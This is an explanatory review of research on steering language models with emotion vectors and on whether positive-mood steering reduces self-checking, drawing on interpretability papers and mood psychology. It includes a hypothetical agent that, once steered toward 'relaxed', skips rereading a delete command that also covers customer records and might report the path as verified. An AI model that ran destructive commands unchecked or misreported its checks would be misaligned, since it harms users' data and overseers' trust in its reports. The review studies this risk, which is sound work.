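# Does steering a language model toward positive emotion raise its capability and weaken its self-checking?

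## What it means to steer a model's mood, and what self-checking is

Affect steering changes a language model's behavior by altering its internal computation, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next token, a word or piece of a word. Some directions in the space of these numbers represent emotion concepts such as "happy", "calm" or "desperate". Adding such a direction while the model writes changes the tone of the text and, in some experiments, the model's decisions.

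The interest in positive emotions comes from psychology, where researchers have long reported that people in a good mood explore more widely but rely more on rules of thumb and check their work less. Language models learn from human writing, so they may reproduce this pattern. If they do, steering them toward positive emotion might raise their test scores but make them check their work less carefully.

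Suppose an agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer to complete a task, has to delete old log files from a server. It writes a delete command, rereads it against the folder listing, finds that the path also covers customer records, and narrows it. An engineer then adds a "relaxed" direction to the model's activations. The agent now spends less time on dead ends and finishes more jobs per week, but it no longer rereads commands before running them. A benchmark that counts finished jobs would show an improvement as long as the paths were correct. Testing whether real models behave this way requires defining exactly what the engineer added and what the agent stopped doing.

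### How researchers make an emotion vector

Most later work takes as its reference the method that Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They began with 171 emotion words, including "happy", "excited", "calm" and "relaxed". For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, twelve on each of 100 topics. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensation, dialogue and circumstance.

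The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They averaged the activations within each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then averaged across all the stories for one emotion. Call the result m_e for emotion e. Much of m_e has nothing to do with e, since it also reflects the fact that the text is English, and fiction, and a paragraph long. Subtracting the mean over all the emotions takes out what the stories share:

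v_e = m_e − (1/171) Σ_k m_k

The vectors at this stage still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. So the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and computed their principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They kept enough components to account for half the variance and removed from each emotion vector whatever lay along them. With p_j for the components, each of length one:

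v_e ← v_e − Σ_j (v_e · p_j) p_j

What remains is the emotion vector. Sofroniew and colleagues note that their qualitative findings also hold without this last step.

One test of whether such a vector tracks meaning, and not just emotional vocabulary, varied only the number of milligrams of Tylenol that a user reported taking in a message. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, reports that activity along "afraid" rose and activity along "calm" fell as the dose became life-threatening.

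### The steering formula

Steering itself is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the model's activation at one layer and one token, a list of thousands of numbers. The emotion vector v is a list of the same length. The number α sets how much of v to add, and a negative α steers the model away from the emotion. The later layers use h' instead of h.

The value of α means little without the lengths of h and v. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore give strengths relative to the average length of the activations at the layer in question, so at 0.05 the added vector is a twentieth as long as the average activation. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, instead scale the added vector to 1, 2.5 or 5 percent of the length of each token's own activation. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language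 Models*, multiply the unscaled difference vector by a constant and add it at every layer, so their strength of 0.15 is not a fraction of the activation's length. The same reported strength may therefore refer to very different changes in different papers.

The usable range can also be narrow. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, raised the steering strength tenfold, from 0.005 to 0.05, and measured perplexity, or how improbable the resulting text is according to a language model. Perplexity rose from 30 to 52 for GPT-2 and from 15 to 1,870 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose output became gibberish. Within the usable range, people notice the change. Diallo and colleagues collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 readers, who perceived the intended emotion more strongly at moderate strengths and still found the text comprehensible.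 The effect was clearest for disgust and fear and barely noticeable for surprise.

Pushing a model in any direction disturbs it somewhat, so a steering result is weak evidence about emotion unless the experiment also tests random directions with pushes of the same size. Khan and colleagues tested fifty random directions on two small Qwen models that judged whether a text was positive or negative. Their pleasant-versus-unpleasant direction at first moved the judgments less than the most effective random direction did. It moved them more only after they removed its neutral components.

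### Valence and arousal

Psychologists commonly describe emotions with two dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Excitement and relaxation are both pleasant but differ in arousal, as do anger and sadness, which are both unpleasant.

The emotion vectors have roughly this layout. Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of their 171 vectors. The first component explained about a quarter of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, which they had for 45 of the emotions. The second component correlated at 0.66 with rated arousal. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) fitted the two axes directly in one Llama and two Qwen models. They found the emotions arranged roughly in a circle, as in the "circumplex"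 that the psychologist James Russell proposed in 1980.

"Positive emotion" is too coarse a label for an intervention because positive emotions differ in arousal. The "happy" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 most strongly promotes the tokens "excited", "excitement" and "exciting", whereas "calm" promotes fragments of "leisure" and "relax". Adding "happy" therefore adds a fair amount of arousal too. Even a purpose-built valence axis does not fully solve this. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama's text toward the pleasant end, its arousal score rose by 0.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.50 when they steered along the arousal axis itself. Arousal also had a more consistent effect than valence on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. So if an "excited" vector made a model careless, we could conclude little about a "relaxed" one, and a study that averages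 over happy, excited and calm could cancel out two real effects.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training raised activity along vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered it along vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". Steering such a model toward excitement therefore starts from a state that training has already shifted, and probably undoes part of that shift.

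### Do other models have the same vectors?

The valence result mostly replicates. In the closest replication, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) kept the 171 words, the story prompt and the cleaning step but changed the model to the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no assistant training. The first component correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. Hollowell's follow-up, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026), ran the same procedure on six Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, with and without assistant training, and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 in all of them.

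Arousal, the axis an experimenter would use to separate "relaxed" from "excited" in an open model, is less reliable. Across those six models its correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. In the first study it reached 0.67, but only with the full set of emotions and in the later layers. With random subsets of 27 emotions the median fell to 0.43, and Hollowell declined to count arousal as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation also depends on which model writes the stories. It tested two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, on stories written by each of them. The arousal correlation peaked above 0.4 in both models with Gemma's stories, but never passed 0.21 with Apertus's.

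The same study found valence in both models, but in Gemma-4-E4B it was strong in the early layers and then faded, while in Apertus-8B it appeared only in the second half of the network. Using the layer from the Claude study, about two-thirds of the way through, would therefore suit Apertus-8B but not Gemma-4-E4B.

Jeong reports the only discouraging result. In small models from five families, no pair of opposite emotions had vectors pointing in opposite directions, and even "happy" and "sad" had a positive similarity, 0.32 in the best case. Jeong suggests this may be a limit of small models, but also notes that their activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone, which makes them all look similar. A simpler explanation may be that Jeong subtracted the activations for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all emotions. Subtracting neutral text leaves whatever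 emotional passages have in common in every vector, and that shared part alone raises the similarities. Hollowell used the original method on a 2-billion-parameter model and found a clear valence axis. Jeong's vectors did still steer the models, and an independent emotion classifier detected the intended shift in 37 of 40 comparisons.

Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered a model, so they agree with the Claude study only on how the vectors are arranged, not on how they affect behaviour. The vectors are also less precise than their labels suggest, picking out emotional passages fairly well but single words badly. Hollowell searched 25 million tokens of ordinary text for the point where each vector peaks, and for 90 of the 171 vectors that point was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top passages for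 both "desperate" and "surprised".

### Concepts, not feelings

An emotion vector represents the concept of an emotion. The same "afraid" direction is active when the model processes a frightened user, a frightened character in a novel, or a reply in which the assistant expresses alarm. Emotion vectors track the emotion most relevant to the next few tokens, and their activity fades when the topic changes. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a signal that would carry a speaker's emotional state through a whole conversation. They did not find a convincing one, but they say the model may store such a state in a form their method misses. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

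Steering with a "relaxed" vector at every token holds constant a representation that normally fluctuates, so the word "mood" arguably describes the intervention better than it describes anything in the unsteered model.

Emotion researchers Goldenberg and Gross think that even "functional emotions", the term Sofroniew and colleagues use for the vectors' influence on behaviour, goes too far. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that the vectors are semantic representations of emotion concepts. They point out that human fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, whereas a language model performs the same fixed computation for every token, and an emotion vector shifts its output just as any other feature of the context would. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise argues that the evidence is stronger for emotion concepts than for complete artificial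 emotions. The objection has less force for agents than for single replies. An agent can spend more or fewer tokens on a problem, and a vector that changed how long it reasons before acting would come closer to the reorganised processing that Goldenberg and Gross ask to see. Researchers can measure whether a steered agent rereads its commands without settling this dispute.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

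Steering is one of three ways to change a model's mood. In prompting, someone adds emotional text to the input, such as a remark that the task is very important to the user's career. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples with the desired tone, which permanently changes its weights. According to Diallo and colleagues, prompts are fragile and provide no direct control over intensity, fine-tuning takes effort to train and deploy, and steering is adjusted with a single number and needs no retraining.

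The side effects matter more for an experiment on checking. A prompt that asks for cheerfulness is also an instruction, and a model may write fewer caveats because they don't fit the requested style. Fine-tuning on warm replies also teaches whatever else those replies contain, including any tendency to agree. Steering adds no words, but it can push activations outside their normal range. The methods overlap inside the model. Sun and colleagues put negative emotional phrases in front of prompts and found that the activations moved toward lower valence and lower arousal, but this alone doesn't mean that results from one method transfer to another.

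Persona vectors are similar to emotion vectors. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes directions for traits such as sycophancy, which researchers compute as the difference between a model's activations when it shows the trait and when it does not. Steering against an unwanted trait after fine-tuning suppressed it but also lowered scores on a general knowledge test, so adding a vector can reduce capability even when done for a benign purpose.

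### The parts of self-checking

Self-checking is what a person or model does to find and correct its own errors before committing to an answer or action. The agent on the log server chose to reread the command, found the fault in the path and fixed it. It could also have told its user how sure it was. Steering might affect any of these without affecting the others.

A model chooses to check its work partly by writing a few words that open the check. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that planted errors in models' reasoning and let them continue. Even models without special training for long reasoning sometimes broke off to write "let me double-check that". Affect may be involved. In training transcripts of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors active where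 the model repeatedly checked its answers. This correlation comes from hand-picked transcripts and does not show that unease causes the rechecking. Sun and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism. They found that the typical opening words of a refusal lie toward the unpleasant, low-arousal part of the space, so steering makes those words more or less likely. Words that open a check, such as "wait", might behave the same way, but Sun and colleagues tested only refusal and sycophancy. More checking is not always better. In one of the Claude transcripts, the model gave its final answer, 22 words, and then checked again.

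*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) measures detecting, locating and correcting an error as separate abilities. It reports that a Claude model detected 10 percent of its own errors, while the older GPT-3.5 detected 82 percent. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that detection depends on a model's architecture. It separately hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder for them to correct. If so, a steered model that makes different mistakes could appear worse at correcting itself without having lost any ability to do so.

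It is less clear how much of the difficulty is in finding errors and how much is in fixing them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) treats finding as the main difficulty, on the grounds that models can repair an error once someone shows them where it is but cannot reliably locate it themselves. Two other experiments suggest that fixing is hard too. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, corrected 16.9 percent of its wrong solutions when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9 percent when given hints about the likely location of the error. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) used a small classifier that reads a model's activations and flags likely mistakes. It correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but prompting the model to look again repaired at most 11.8 percent of them. Newer models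 may well do better, but one ability can still change without the other, so an experimenter who records only whether the final answer improved cannot tell which of them steering has changed.

The last part of self-checking is stating the right confidence, which does not depend on the other parts. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence should be correct. A relaxed agent that skips the reread but reports that it has not verified the path has checked less without misleading anyone. If it instead reports the path as verified, its user has no reason to check.

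## Psychological theories of why good mood might loosen checking

Psychologists have offered at least eight theories that could explain why a person in a good mood might check less, though two or three of them imply that the person will check more under some conditions. The theories differ on whether mood changes how the person interprets the situation, how much attention they have free, what they want to avoid, or how much they trust what they already know. A language model might share some of these features but not others.

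Most of the research uses a film clip or a writing task about a memory to make people mildly happy or mildly sad, then compares the two groups. Without a neutral group, a difference between them could come from either sadness making people careful or happiness making them careless.

### Feeling good as a sign that nothing is wrong

The best-known explanation is feelings-as-information theory, which Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore began to develop in 1983. According to the theory, people treat their current feelings as evidence about whatever they are thinking about. For example, someone who feels good because the weather is sunny concludes that life in general is going well.

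Schwarz (2010) recounts in *Feelings-as-Information Theory* that the extension to checking came from a failed prediction. He and his colleagues expected sad people to be busy explaining their mood and so have less attention for judging an argument. In their 1990 experiment, however, the sad participants weighed the arguments and the happy ones did not. He reasoned that people usually feel bad when they are threatened or fail to get what they want, and good otherwise, so mood gives them a rough summary of their situation. In his account, people adjust their thinking to that summary. They go through the details when a bad mood suggests a problem, whereas a good mood suggests that the usual routines will do and that trying something new is fairly safe.

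An early version of the theory held that happy people were less able or less willing to think analytically. Schwarz has dropped that claim and now holds that they are able and willing, but that their mood gives them no reason to. The effect should then vanish when they have another reason to think analytically, such as being told to attend to the arguments or expecting to justify a judgment. It should also vanish when they learn that their mood has an irrelevant cause. Other signs that a situation is harmless should have the same effect as a good mood. Schwarz cites support for all three predictions, including experiments in which a speaker's smile or reddish paper made people less critical of a message.

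The prediction about causes held only for sad participants in the 1983 experiments. Pointing out where a mood came from changed their judgments but not those of happy participants. Schwarz attributes this to happy people being less inclined to do the analysis needed to trace a mood to its cause. That is consistent with the theory, but it explains away a failed prediction about happy moods, the ones that matter here. A 1994 persuasion experiment that he cites did remove the mood effect by making people aware of the cause.

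What people conclude from a feeling also depends on the question they ask themselves. Leonard Martin and colleagues had happy and sad people list birds. Happy people stopped sooner when asking themselves whether they were satisfied with their list, apparently because they took their good mood as satisfaction, but they carried on longer when asking whether they were enjoying the task. Someone rereading a report usually asks whether it is good enough, so a good mood should cut the rereading short. If the rereading were turned into a game, a good mood should prolong it.

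### Too little attention, or a mood to protect

Diane Mackie and Leila Worth proposed in 1989 that happy people lack the capacity to check because a good mood takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold and compare information, and leaves less of it for the task. If so, telling happy people to be careful should help little, and they should do worse on a second task done at the same time. The second prediction has failed in at least one direct test, an experiment that Schwarz describes in which happy people did better than sad people on a concentration test while following a story. In their 2018 review, *Affective Ingredients*, Gasper and Spencer conclude that capacity explanations have fallen out of favour and that positive affect may even increase capacity.

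Another possibility is that happy people could check but would rather not spoil their mood. Alice Isen proposed an early form of this idea, which Duane Wegener, Richard Petty and Stephen Smith developed into the hedonic contingency hypothesis in 1995. It holds that happy people have more to lose from an unpleasant task than sad people do, so they pay more attention to how a task will feel. They should therefore skim a depressing message but read a cheerful one closely, and Gasper and Spencer review several experiments that found this. If the same applies to checking one's own work, happy people will avoid the checks most likely to reveal a mistake and willingly repeat the ones that confirm success.

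The mood-as-resource model, from Rajagopal Raghunathan and Yaacov Trope, predicts nearly the reverse for bad news about oneself: a good mood makes criticism easier to tolerate. Gasper and Spencer reconcile the two predictions by proposing that the effect depends on whether the person needs the information. In a 2012 study by Gasper and Zawadzki, people in a good mood sought out more criticism when they needed help, whereas people in a bad mood sought more of it when they did not. If that holds up, a cheerful engineer would look hard for faults in a plan that is visibly failing but not in one that seems fine, where hidden errors could then do damage.

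### Relying on what one already knows

Herbert Bless and Klaus Fiedler attribute the effects of good mood to how people use what they already know, rather than to laziness. In Bless's account, a good mood makes people trust their general knowledge more, meaning scripts for familiar situations, stereotypes and practised routines. Using that knowledge takes less effort, but the reduced effort is a by-product. In Fiedler's version of the same contrast, good moods favour assimilation, fitting new information into what one already knows, while bad moods favour accommodation, revising what one knows to fit the new information.

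If good mood makes people lazy, they should remember a story badly all round. If it makes them rely on general knowledge, such as a script of how events usually go, they should "remember" typical events that never came up, yet notice events that break the script. Happy people showed the second pattern in the story experiment that counted against the capacity account. Their reliance on general knowledge should also have limits. *The moderating role of specific self-efficacy in the impact of positive mood* summarises Bless's model as saying that happy people begin to process information efficiently once general knowledge does not apply or the task is complex.

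This means that a good mood should make errors that look normal harder to notice. A reader relying on routine would approve the delete command on the log server if it had the usual form and a plausible path, but would still stop at a command with a strange flag. Relying on routine can also help. Fiedler and colleagues found that happy people draw conclusions from smaller samples, which can make their decisions faster and more often correct.

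In predictive accounts of the brain, perception combines expectations with incoming signals, weighting each by how reliable it seems. *Mood modulations of emotional word processing* (Kopaeva, Blomberg and Roll, 2026) reviews models in which mood sets these weights. In these models, a brain in a good mood assumes the world is safe and controllable, so it gives more weight to signals that fit this assumption and less to signs of threat or instability. Unlike in Bless's account, a sad person is not simply more open to the facts, because they also discount evidence that things are fine.

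Van Berkum, De Goede and colleagues (2013) similarly found, in *How robust is the language architecture?*, that readers in a good mood anticipated whom a sentence would mention next, and that a bad mood eliminated this anticipation. Mood hardly changed their response to grammatical errors. So relying more on expectation need not weaken every kind of error detection.

### Broader or more thorough thinking

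According to Barbara Fredrickson's broaden-and-build theory, fear prepares a person for a few urgent actions, whereas joy or contentment widens the range of things they notice and consider doing. In this theory, good moods serve to build lasting skills and relationships through the resulting play and exploration. The theory doesn't directly cover checking. A broader view could help someone see that a plan conflicts with another project, but it could also make them miss a wrong digit.

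Isen later went further in rejecting the idea that happy people are careless. She held that positive affect makes thinking more flexible and more thorough, at least when the matter is important or interesting. People in a good mood see more connections between pieces of information, consider more possibilities and depend less on the first answer that comes to mind. The evidence includes a study in which physicians were less prone to anchoring, or sticking too close to an initial guess, when they were in a good mood.

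*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) tests how happy people respond to missing information, where Isen's view and the rules-of-thumb view predict opposite results. A shopper who relies on rules of thumb should judge a product from the features in the advertisement and not notice what is left out. A thorough shopper should notice the gap and hold back. Across four experiments, the happier participants held back more. The paper gives two possible reasons. Happy people may analyse the details, as Isen thought, or they may notice the gap by comparing the advertisement with a stored picture of what such a product needs. The second reason is close to Bless's theory, so the result counts against simple carelessness but doesn't settle whether Isen or Bless is right.

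### Accounts without a fixed link between mood and style

Jeffrey Huntsinger, Linda Isbell and Clore propose that a positive feeling encourages whatever style of thinking is currently active and a negative feeling discourages it, so a good mood favours no particular style. In their affect-as-cognitive-feedback account, happy people normally rely on the big picture and on stereotypes because most people do so by default. Clore reached this view by changing the default, according to *Cognition Colored by Emotion*, the Association for Psychological Science's report of his award address. After a first task that made people concentrate on details, happy people stayed with the details and sad people moved to the big picture. The usual pattern also reversed among committed egalitarians, who became more egalitarian in a good mood and showed some bias in a bad one.

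This account predicts that a person who has just been working through a checklist will check more carefully when happy than when sad. It also explains why some studies find no effect of mood, since mood has nothing to strengthen when no thinking style is active. Gasper and Spencer doubt that the account is as revolutionary as it looks. Bless and Burger count practised procedures as prior knowledge, so a detail-focused first task may change which knowledge happy people rely on. The two accounts would then predict the same behaviour and disagree about whether people trust their knowledge or whatever is on their mind.

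Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones object on different grounds. They argue that the breadth of thinking depends on motivational intensity, the strength of the urge to approach or avoid something. Harmon-Jones, Gable and Price (2012) point out in *The influence of affective states varying in motivational intensity on cognitive scope* that earlier studies mostly compared amusement, which gives people no urge to approach anything, with fear, which gives them a strong urge to get away. Desire is also pleasant, but people who want something concentrate on it and ignore their surroundings. Once they get it, they relax and look around for the next opportunity.

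An eager engineer would then read the delete command closely but overlook the customer records elsewhere in the listing, while a contented one might take in the whole listing but miss the typing error in the path. *No Correlation Between Mood or Motivation and the Processing of Global and Local Information* describes a related trade-off in task switching. Pleasant states with little motivation made people more flexible but more distractible, while pleasant states with high motivation reduced distraction but made people persist with an approach too long.

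Harmon-Jones and colleagues distinguish motivational intensity from arousal, although the two are similar. Comedy excites people without making them want anything, and it widens attention. Pedalling an exercise bike raised participants' heart rates but did not change their attention. Other researchers think arousal is the better explanation. Larissa Tiedens and Susan Linton point to certainty instead. They found that contented people, who feel sure of things, gave less weight to the quality of an argument than surprised or worried people did. On that view, "relaxed" is the riskier pleasant state for a checker because it brings confidence.

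The evidence for the motivational account has weakened. Goodhew, Denniston and colleagues (2025), in *A registered conceptual replication and extension of Gable and Harmon-Jones (2008)*, note that a key early experiment compared pictures of desserts with pictures of rocks but never measured how much people wanted either, and that people also found the desserts more pleasant. In their replication with new pictures, people rated the desserts as more pleasant and more desirable, but the breadth of their attention did not change. Nor did it vary with individual ratings of pleasantness, which also counts against the broadening claim in Fredrickson's theory.

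### Where the predictions differ

These theories are easier to tell apart by testing people who are told to be accurate, given a dull task, or put in a pleasant, highly aroused state than by simply comparing happy and sad people. Several entries below are inferences from a theory's mechanism, not predictions its proponents have published.

| Theory | People hear that accuracy matters | The task is dull | The pleasant state is high in arousal |
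|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings-as-information | Happy people check as well as others | Less checking, since nothing else calls for effort | No change; pleasantness carries the signal |
| Limited capacity | Checking stays worse | Little loss if the task is also easy | Worse, if excitement takes up more attention |
| Mood maintenance | Checking recovers if the need outweighs the unpleasantness | Least checking, since dull work spoils the mood | No separate prediction |
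| Assimilation (Bless, Fiedler) | More attention to detail | Reliance on routine; errors that look normal slip through | No separate prediction |
| Broaden-and-build | No clear prediction | Attention drifts to other possibilities | Still broadens |
| Flexible, thorough thinking (Isen) | Happy people check better than others | Little or no advantage | No separate prediction |
| Cognitive feedback | Happy people check more than sad people, if the instruction makes careful thinking active | More of whatever style the task has set off | No change; pleasantness endorses the active style |
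| Motivational intensity | Narrow focus, if people are eager to be accurate | Broad, distractible attention | Narrow focus if the state is eager; no change if it is only aroused |

The accuracy column matters most for AI agents, because they are often told to be careful. If Schwarz is right, that instruction should keep a happy person from being careless, but it would not if Mackie and Worth were right.

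### Which mechanisms could a language model share?

Mood maintenance is the theory least likely to carry over to language models. It assumes that people avoid looking for mistakes because finding one would make them feel worse. When an engineer adds a "happy" vector at every token, the amount added stays the same even if the model finds a mistake, so in that sense the model has no mood to lose. It could still imitate people who avoid bad news, because its training text describes many of them.

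The capacity account is hardly more convincing because, as Goldenberg and Gross pointed out, a language model does a fixed amount of computation per token. Strong steering can still interfere with other information in the activations, but comparing it with steering in random directions would reveal that interference.

The two parts of feelings-as-information theory apply differently to a model. The first is that people save effort when nothing seems to require it. Checking causes a model no discomfort, but training that rewards short answers could make it tend to stop early. The second is that people infer the state of the world from a feeling, and this kind of inference doesn't require a body. As the Tylenol test showed, the "calm" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5 already carries information about how safe a situation is, so adding "calm" may give the model false evidence of safety. Experiments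 on agents can examine this interpretation. Schwarz's theory also suggests a control, in which researchers tell the model that someone has artificially raised its "calm" activity and see whether the effect shrinks, as it should in people who learn the true source of their mood. If the effect didn't shrink, the result would be hard to interpret, because the model may have no way to connect that sentence with its own activations.

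Assimilation seems the most likely of these explanations to apply to language models. A language model combines what it learned in training with what the prompt contains, and it can give too much weight to either. Kopaeva and colleagues describe mood as adjusting a similar balance, although the predictive theories they draw on also give the body's internal signals a role in emotion. Steering with a "relaxed" vector might then make a model fill in the typical file path instead of reading the actual one.

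Clore compares affect with reward, which strengthens whatever response it follows. The comparison holds only loosely for a language model, since steering, unlike reward in training, leaves no lasting change. But the pattern is easy to find in text, where people write "great, that works" and go on as before, or write "something's off" and try another approach. A model that learned this pattern might continue with its current method when steered toward happiness, even if that method is careful checking. It could learn eagerness in the same way, from characters who rush toward what they want.

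Language models learn from text that records both how people behaved in various moods and what writers believe about moods, such as that carefree people leave the door unlocked and anxious people go back to check. A model could reproduce the belief even where the effect in people is small or fails to replicate, a complication that experiments on people do not have. Clore reports a reversal in which happy people pay more attention to detail after a detailed task. Testing models for this reversal would better distinguish the effect from the belief, because few novelists would think to write it, but the test is imperfect because models are also trained on psychology papers.

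## Experiments on people: good mood, creativity and exploration

People in a good mood do slightly better on tests of creativity than people in a neutral one, and in some experiments they are also easier to distract. There is much more evidence for the effect on creativity than for the effect on distractibility, where the evidence comes mainly from small experiments that later work has only partly confirmed.

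### How researchers put people in a good mood

Researchers usually create a good mood with a film clip, a small gift, music, pleasant photographs or a happy memory. Naranowicz (2022) reviews these methods in *Mood effects on semantic processes* and reports that film clips have the strongest effect and work best at about two minutes long. In the script in UBC Vision Lab's *Mood Induction Procedures*, the experimenter plays music and directly asks participants to make themselves as happy, sad, anxious or calm as they comfortably can by thinking about an event from their own lives.

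Participants who know which mood the experimenter wants may report it just to be helpful. Films change reported mood most when researchers tell participants what the films are for, and Naranowicz considers it an open question whether participants then feel the mood more strongly or just report what is expected. Participants who believe that happy people are creative might also try harder on a creativity test. Giving participants candy without explaining why largely avoids this problem.

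Good moods are also harder to create than bad ones, since unpleasant material shifts reported mood nearly twice as much as pleasant material does, and most people arrive at the laboratory mildly happy already. A "happy" group may therefore be only a little happier than a "neutral" one, so a study that finds no difference may not have raised mood enough. When a study does find a difference, random assignment shows that the film caused it, but not that the mood did. For example, a comedy also gets people used to seeing things in two ways at once, which might help on a creativity test whatever their mood.

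### The candle problem and remote associations

In the best-known experiment, Alice Isen, Kimberly Daubman and Gary Nowicki (1987) showed people either a comedy clip or a neutral one, then asked them to attach a candle to the wall, using a book of matches and a box of tacks, so that it would burn without dripping wax on the table or floor. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Most of the difficulty lies in seeing the box as more than a container. *Improving the neural mechanisms of cognition through the pursuit of happiness* (Subramaniam and Vinogradov, 2013) reports that people who had watched the comedy were better at this.

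Isen's team found a similar benefit on the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that connects three others. For "tennis", "stick" and "same", the answer is "match". People have to get past the obvious associations and reject candidates that fit only one or two of the words. If a good mood stopped people from checking candidates altogether, their scores would probably fall.

Even a few seconds of pleasantness may help people with this kind of problem. *Phasic Affective Modulation of Creativity* reports that people did better after harmonious chords than after dissonant ones, with the chords changing from one problem to the next. But in three experiments by Threadgold and Marsh (2019), people did worse on a version of the test with continuous background music than in quiet. In the third experiment, this happened whether or not the music had put them in a good mood.

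### The size of the creative benefit

*A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 effect sizes and found that positive moods produced more creativity than neutral ones. The effect was small, with a correlation of 0.15. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person in a positive mood outscores a randomly chosen person in a neutral mood about 58 percent of the time.

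The difference in creativity between positive and negative moods was 0.04 and not statistically significant, partly because "negative" covers moods with different effects. Fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity, while sadness made no difference. Among positive moods, happiness, which is activating, helped more than relaxation did.

De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad, in *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood creativity link*, describe two routes from arousal to creativity. Activating moods lead people to produce more ideas and more original ones. Pleasant activating moods, such as happiness, do this by making people more flexible, and unpleasant ones, such as anger, by making them more persistent. Calm and sad moods do less to support either route. Counting ideas alone would therefore not show that happy and angry people had reached them differently.

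Individual experiments support the benefit less well than the average suggests. *The impact of spontaneous and induced mood states on problem solving* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) cites the meta-analysis and a 2009 review by Davis as evidence for the benefit, but describes more recent results as "increasingly mixed". It also notes that only one of the four experiments by Isen's team directly compared positive, neutral and negative moods. In a 1997 study by Kaufman and Vosburg, happy people did worst on classic insight problems, the reverse of the usual pattern. In a 2017 study by Tidikis, Ash and Collier, a highly aroused good mood helped more than a calm one, as the meta-analysis would predict.

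Shen and colleagues gave 48 Chinese word puzzles to 102 students and analysed the results of 77. Students who arrived in a better mood solved more puzzles, both by sudden insight and step by step. Looking at pleasant pictures did not produce the same general benefit. The pictures' clearest effect was that unpleasant ones led to more step-by-step solutions than neutral ones. Because the experiment did not assign the students' moods on arrival, other factors, such as sleep or confidence, could explain why the happier students did better. If journals rejected many studies that found no effect, the true correlation is also below 0.15.

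### Overall shape or detail

Karen Gasper and Gerald Clore (2002) asked people to write about a happy or sad event in their lives and then to match figures. Each figure was a large square or triangle made up of small squares or triangles. Participants chose which of two figures looked more like a target. One had the target's overall shape and the other had its small parts. Happy participants chose the overall shape more often than sad ones. Barbara Fredrickson and Christine Branigan (2005) found the same preference using films and a neutral comparison group, so sadness alone cannot explain it.

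Fredrickson and Branigan took this as a sign that good moods broaden attention. Bendall and Thompson (2015) disagree in *Emotion has no impact on attention in a change detection flicker task*. People normally take in the overall shape first and have to suppress it to concentrate on the parts. A good mood might strengthen that habit without broadening attention.

An experiment by Nicola Baumann and Julius Kuhl complicates both interpretations. Participants had to find a shape that was sometimes the whole figure and sometimes one of its parts. When it was a part, people in a good mood found it faster than people in a neutral or bad mood. This task measures ability, whereas the matching task measures preference because it has no right answer. Happy people may prefer the overall shape and still find the detail quickly when the task requires it. *Does Emotion Directly Tune the Scope of Attention?*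 also argues against a fixed link between mood and focus, consistent with the cognitive-feedback account.

Bad moods can also broaden attention. In *The Blues Broaden, but the Nasty Narrows*, sadness broadened attention compared with a neutral state, while disgust narrowed it. This fits the theory that the breadth of attention depends more on how strongly an emotion urges people to act than on how pleasant it is.

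### More associations, more distraction

Gillian Rowe, Jacob Hirsh and Adam Anderson (2007) looked for both a benefit and a drawback of good mood in the same study. They used music to make participants happy or sad, and had them read facts about Canada to put them in a neutral mood. Participants took a remote associates test. They also did a task in which they identified the middle letter of a row while ignoring the letters on either side, which either matched it ("N N N N N") or did not ("H H N H H"). The researchers varied the distance between the middle letter and its neighbours.

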